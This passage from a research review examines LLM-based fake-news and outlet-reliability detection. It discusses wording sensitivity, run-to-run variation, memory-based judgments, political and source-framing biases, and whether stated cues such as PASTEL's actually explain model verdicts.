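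The researchers then combined the factual judgements for each of 300 outlets to predict its factuality rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. Their predictions, which were for whole outlets rather than individual stories, were 90% accurate, rising to 95% when they gave recent articles more weight.

### Sensitivity to wording

*Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) warns that slightly rephrasing a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy on the same claims. When Maggini and colleagues replaced a general instruction with an expert's definition of fake news, Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on Spanish news fell by 0.275. The model may have been using a different definition of its own.

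Cue analysis seems to make results depend less on how the question is worded. Modzelewski and colleagues tried three wordings of the direct question with each model, then added the persuasion analysis to each wording. For Claude 3 Haiku, F1 ranged from 0.588 to 0.780 without the analysis and from 0.774 to 0.797 with it. Averaged over the five models, the gap between the best and worst wording shrank from 0.07 to 0.02. Haiku did almost as well with the best direct question alone as it did with the analysis, but a user with no labelled articles would not know which wording to choose.

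A language model can give different answers even to identical prompts. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* reran DeepSeek on the 249 true entertainment articles it had labelled fake, using the setting meant to minimise randomness, and DeepSeek labelled 94 of them real. Many of these misjudged articles were probably borderline cases, so its answers would change less often for ordinary articles. Still, a platform that removed an article based on one answer would be relying partly on chance.

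Telling DeepSeek to act as an expert in entertainment journalism corrected 77 of the 155 remaining errors without a detectable loss of recall. Some of those 77 answers would probably have changed on another run even without the instruction. The same instruction did not help GPT-5.2. In a pilot test, it corrected 3 of 33 errors but turned 7 correct answers into errors.

### Answers given from memory

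The model needs outside knowledge to answer two of PASTEL's questions: whether a cited source has low credibility and whether reputable outlets reported the same story. PASTEL has no search, so the model has to rely on memory or guess, which works poorly for breaking or local news.

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested how much models rely on what they already know about an outlet. They asked six models to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable, and compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.86 when given the text of each homepage and 0.78 when given only the web address. The homepage text hardly helped GPT-4o mini, which scored 0.79 with it and 0.77 with only the address.

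This knowledge doesn't help with new outlets, and it can be biased. All six models misclassified reliable outlets as unreliable more often when the outlets were right-leaning than when they were centrist or left-leaning. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models associate right-leaning language with misinformation because the two often appear together in their training text.

Using several models would not necessarily correct these errors. Eldifrawi and colleagues describe a study by Yang and Menczer in which nine models rated outlets from memory. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but at about 0.50 with experts' ratings. A label model that estimated their accuracy from their agreement would overestimate it, as it did with the two duplicated signals.

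Naming a source can also influence how a model judges content. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 assessments of statements from four models. The models largely agreed with one another when the prompt did not say who had written a statement. When the prompt attributed it to a Chinese person, all four expressed less agreement with the statement. Answers to questions about an article's evidence or tone could be affected in the same way if the model is shown the source.

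One remedy is to hide the source when asking the model about the text, and to assess the source separately. Eldifrawi and colleagues withheld outlets' names and tested whether Llama 3.3 could still identify the outlets from the text. It identified none of the 60 tested, whose articles were unlikely to have been in its training data.

### Whether the stated cues explain the verdict

A list of cues explains a verdict only if the verdict depends on them. PASTEL meets this condition in its final step, because the label model receives only the 19 answers. Anyone can change an answer and calculate the effect on the verdict. In PCoT, the model receives the text again when it gives its verdict, so the verdict may not depend on its analysis of persuasion. When a model gives a verdict directly and writes a reason alongside it, the verdict is even less certain to depend on that reason.

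The weakness in PASTEL is LLaMa2's answers. Leite and colleagues checked them against the articles' true or fake labels, but not against human answers to the same questions, and some look doubtful. According to the published figures, only 2% of the fake articles PASTEL missed were marked as lacking citations of studies or documents, compared with 73% of those it caught. Many of the missed articles were celebrity gossip or short news stories, so it is hard to believe that 98% of the whole group cited studies or documents. LLaMa2's answers may partly reflect a general impression of each article, which would make "no documents cited" a misleading explanation.

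Loru and colleagues found a similar difficulty with a more elaborate procedure. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose five of six criteria and collected a site's homepage and up to two articles. Separate copies of the model then scored each criterion, and another combined the scores. The model almost always ranked factual accuracy first, but the procedure had no step for checking facts, so the accuracy scores must have come from surface features of the text or from the model's memory. On 27 Italian outlets, the procedure identified all the unreliable ones but also rejected many that NewsGuard considered reliable.

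A better test is to change one cue and see whether the verdict changes. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* rewrote 50 true gossip articles in the style of hard news. If emotional style had caused the models to call true articles fake, they should have made this mistake less often after the rewrite. DeepSeek called five articles fake both before and after, while GPT-5.2 called 11 fake before and 16 after. The rewrites were about 40% shorter, so they may also have removed details that made the stories believable.

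Models' explanations can also depend on how a claim is worded rather than on the evidence. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, 57% of the models' explanations changed to fit a claim after GPT-4o reworded it. *Latent Fact-Checking* trains a classifier on a model's internal activity instead of using its stated answers, but this method doesn't provide the readable reasons that make cues attractive to editors.

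Even an accurate answer about a cue can support a wrong verdict. PASTEL, for example, would rate an article as less suspicious for citing a report, even if the report were invented. By contrast, *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test built from machine-written misinformation, scores how credible an article's sources seem and how well the article imitates journalism, and uses these scores to estimate how hard the falsehood will be to detect.
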